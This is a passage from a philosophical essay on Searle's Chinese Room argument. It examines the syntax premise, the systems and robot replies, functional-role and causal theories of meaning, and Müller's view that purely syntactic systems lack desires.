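Searle told Dennett in 1982 that the real issue between them was how a system of any size, even one as big as the Library of Congress, could attach a meaning to any of its symbols. He thought "neither level", the man or the whole system, could do so, because handling symbols by their shapes is never enough to give them meaning. This argument from syntax does not depend on the man memorizing the rulebook, and it would apply just as well if an engineer replaced him with an electronic processor. Refuting the Part-Of principle, or proving that one head can hold two minds, would not refute this argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more general version from 1990, which Searle derived from what he called axioms: programs are formal, minds have mental contents, and syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.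 He concluded that programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

This is Searle's best argument against the positive claim, and its weak point is still the premise about syntax. In his reply to Kurzweil, he supported that premise by saying that if the man can't get the semantics from the syntax alone, "neither can the whole computer". That again treats the man's failure as evidence about the system. The word "get" is also misleading, because it suggests someone studying the symbols to work out what they mean, which no Chinese speaker does with her own neurons.

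Searle made a stronger objection when he complained that no defender of the systems reply had even begun to show how the system could attach meanings to its symbols. He had no detailed account of how a brain does this either, but he said it was a plain empirical fact that human brains, and some animal brains, cause mental states with content. His position is still better than theirs, because we know from our own case that brains can do it, whereas the two sides don't agree on any case in which a man and a ledger have done it.

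The Internet Encyclopedia reports that some critics argue the symbols in the room already mean something because they are Chinese writing, so the man's work with them is meaningful whether he knows it or not. Searle replied by distinguishing the intrinsic intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of words on paper. A menu in Chinese lists hamburgers because people write and read it that way, but the menu doesn't understand anything. For the system to understand Chinese, the symbols have to mean something to the system.

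### Functional role and causal links

A defender of the positive claim therefore needs a theory of what gives symbols their meaning. On one theory, a symbol gets its meaning from its functional role, which is how it relates to the system's inputs, outputs and other symbols. In the room, the symbol for "burned" leads to the symbols for "angry" and "did not eat" and away from those for "large tip". If the connections among the symbols match those among a Chinese speaker's thoughts closely enough, on this theory the symbols have the same meanings as her thoughts. Rapaport's "syntactic semantics" is a theory of this general kind.

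Such a theory is attractive because it requires nothing the original room lacks. If it is true, Searle's premise about syntax is false and the system may well understand Chinese. But Müller's switches show that one set of connections can fit two subjects, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that the rules for a whole language fit only one.

Symbols might instead get their meaning from causal links with the world, an idea in the spirit of Putnam's brain in a vat. A system's symbol might mean "hamburger" because hamburgers regularly cause the system to produce it, for example through a camera. The robot reply uses this idea by putting the computer inside a robot.

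The original room has no camera, so a defender of the systems reply who relies on causal links is crediting a larger system with understanding, and has given up the claim that the system Searle described understands Chinese. The defender has also given up strong AI's claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. Searle made this point when he said that the robot reply tacitly concedes that there is more to cognition than manipulating symbols. His other objection, that a man inside the robot would only receive more symbols, is again about the man rather than the system.

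The original room may have some causal links to hamburgers after all, since the programmers who wrote the rules had presumably seen them. People often refer to things they know only through others. A man who has never seen a platypus can still ask what a platypus eats, because he means to use the word for the animal that other people call by that name. It is less clear that the system in the room means to do anything.

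### Müller on systems without desires

Müller argues that causal links alone cannot give a system meaningful symbols. People's uses of the word "gold" are causally connected to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Drawing on Putnam's later criticism of causal theories, Müller holds that "gold" refers to the metal partly because speakers want to refer to the metal. A system would therefore need desires or other intentional states before it could acquire a meaningful symbol, and he thinks a purely syntactic system has none.

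Haugeland and others object that no computer is purely syntactic, because it must at least understand its basic instructions. Müller answers with Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely acting in accordance with one. A computer only acts in accordance with its program, so it doesn't understand its instructions, just as a vending machine doesn't understand the coins that make it release a can.

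Müller concludes that Searle was too generous to his opponents. The man in the room understands the instructions, knows that Chinese is a language, and can want to learn it. A real computer has no such person inside it. If the man can't learn Chinese from the symbols even with these advantages, Müller sees even less reason to expect understanding from a system without them. He thinks this gives some support to the inference that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't.

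Müller's argument closes less of the gap than he suggests, because it is about how a system could acquire meaning. The system in the original room does not have to learn Chinese, since the programmers supply all the rules. Müller allows that a computer might have meaning if the meaning were built in from the start. A functional-role theorist can say that it is built in, and that a system with the right organization has thoughts and desires as soon as it begins to run.

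Müller would deny this, because he thinks a purely syntactic system has no intentional states. Both sides can accept that the processor has none, but Searle wanted to conclude that the whole system has none, and a supporter of strong AI will ask for an argument for that. Müller can fairly ask in return how a large enough number of steps, none of which involves a desire, could produce a desire.

Suppose the system hands out a slip that means "I would like a hamburger". On Müller's view, it has produced a sentence but doesn't want anything. A functional-role theorist could say that it does want a hamburger, if the sentence were connected in the right way to the rest of what the system does. But a person who wants a hamburger will usually try to get one, and the system in the original room can only hand out more slips.
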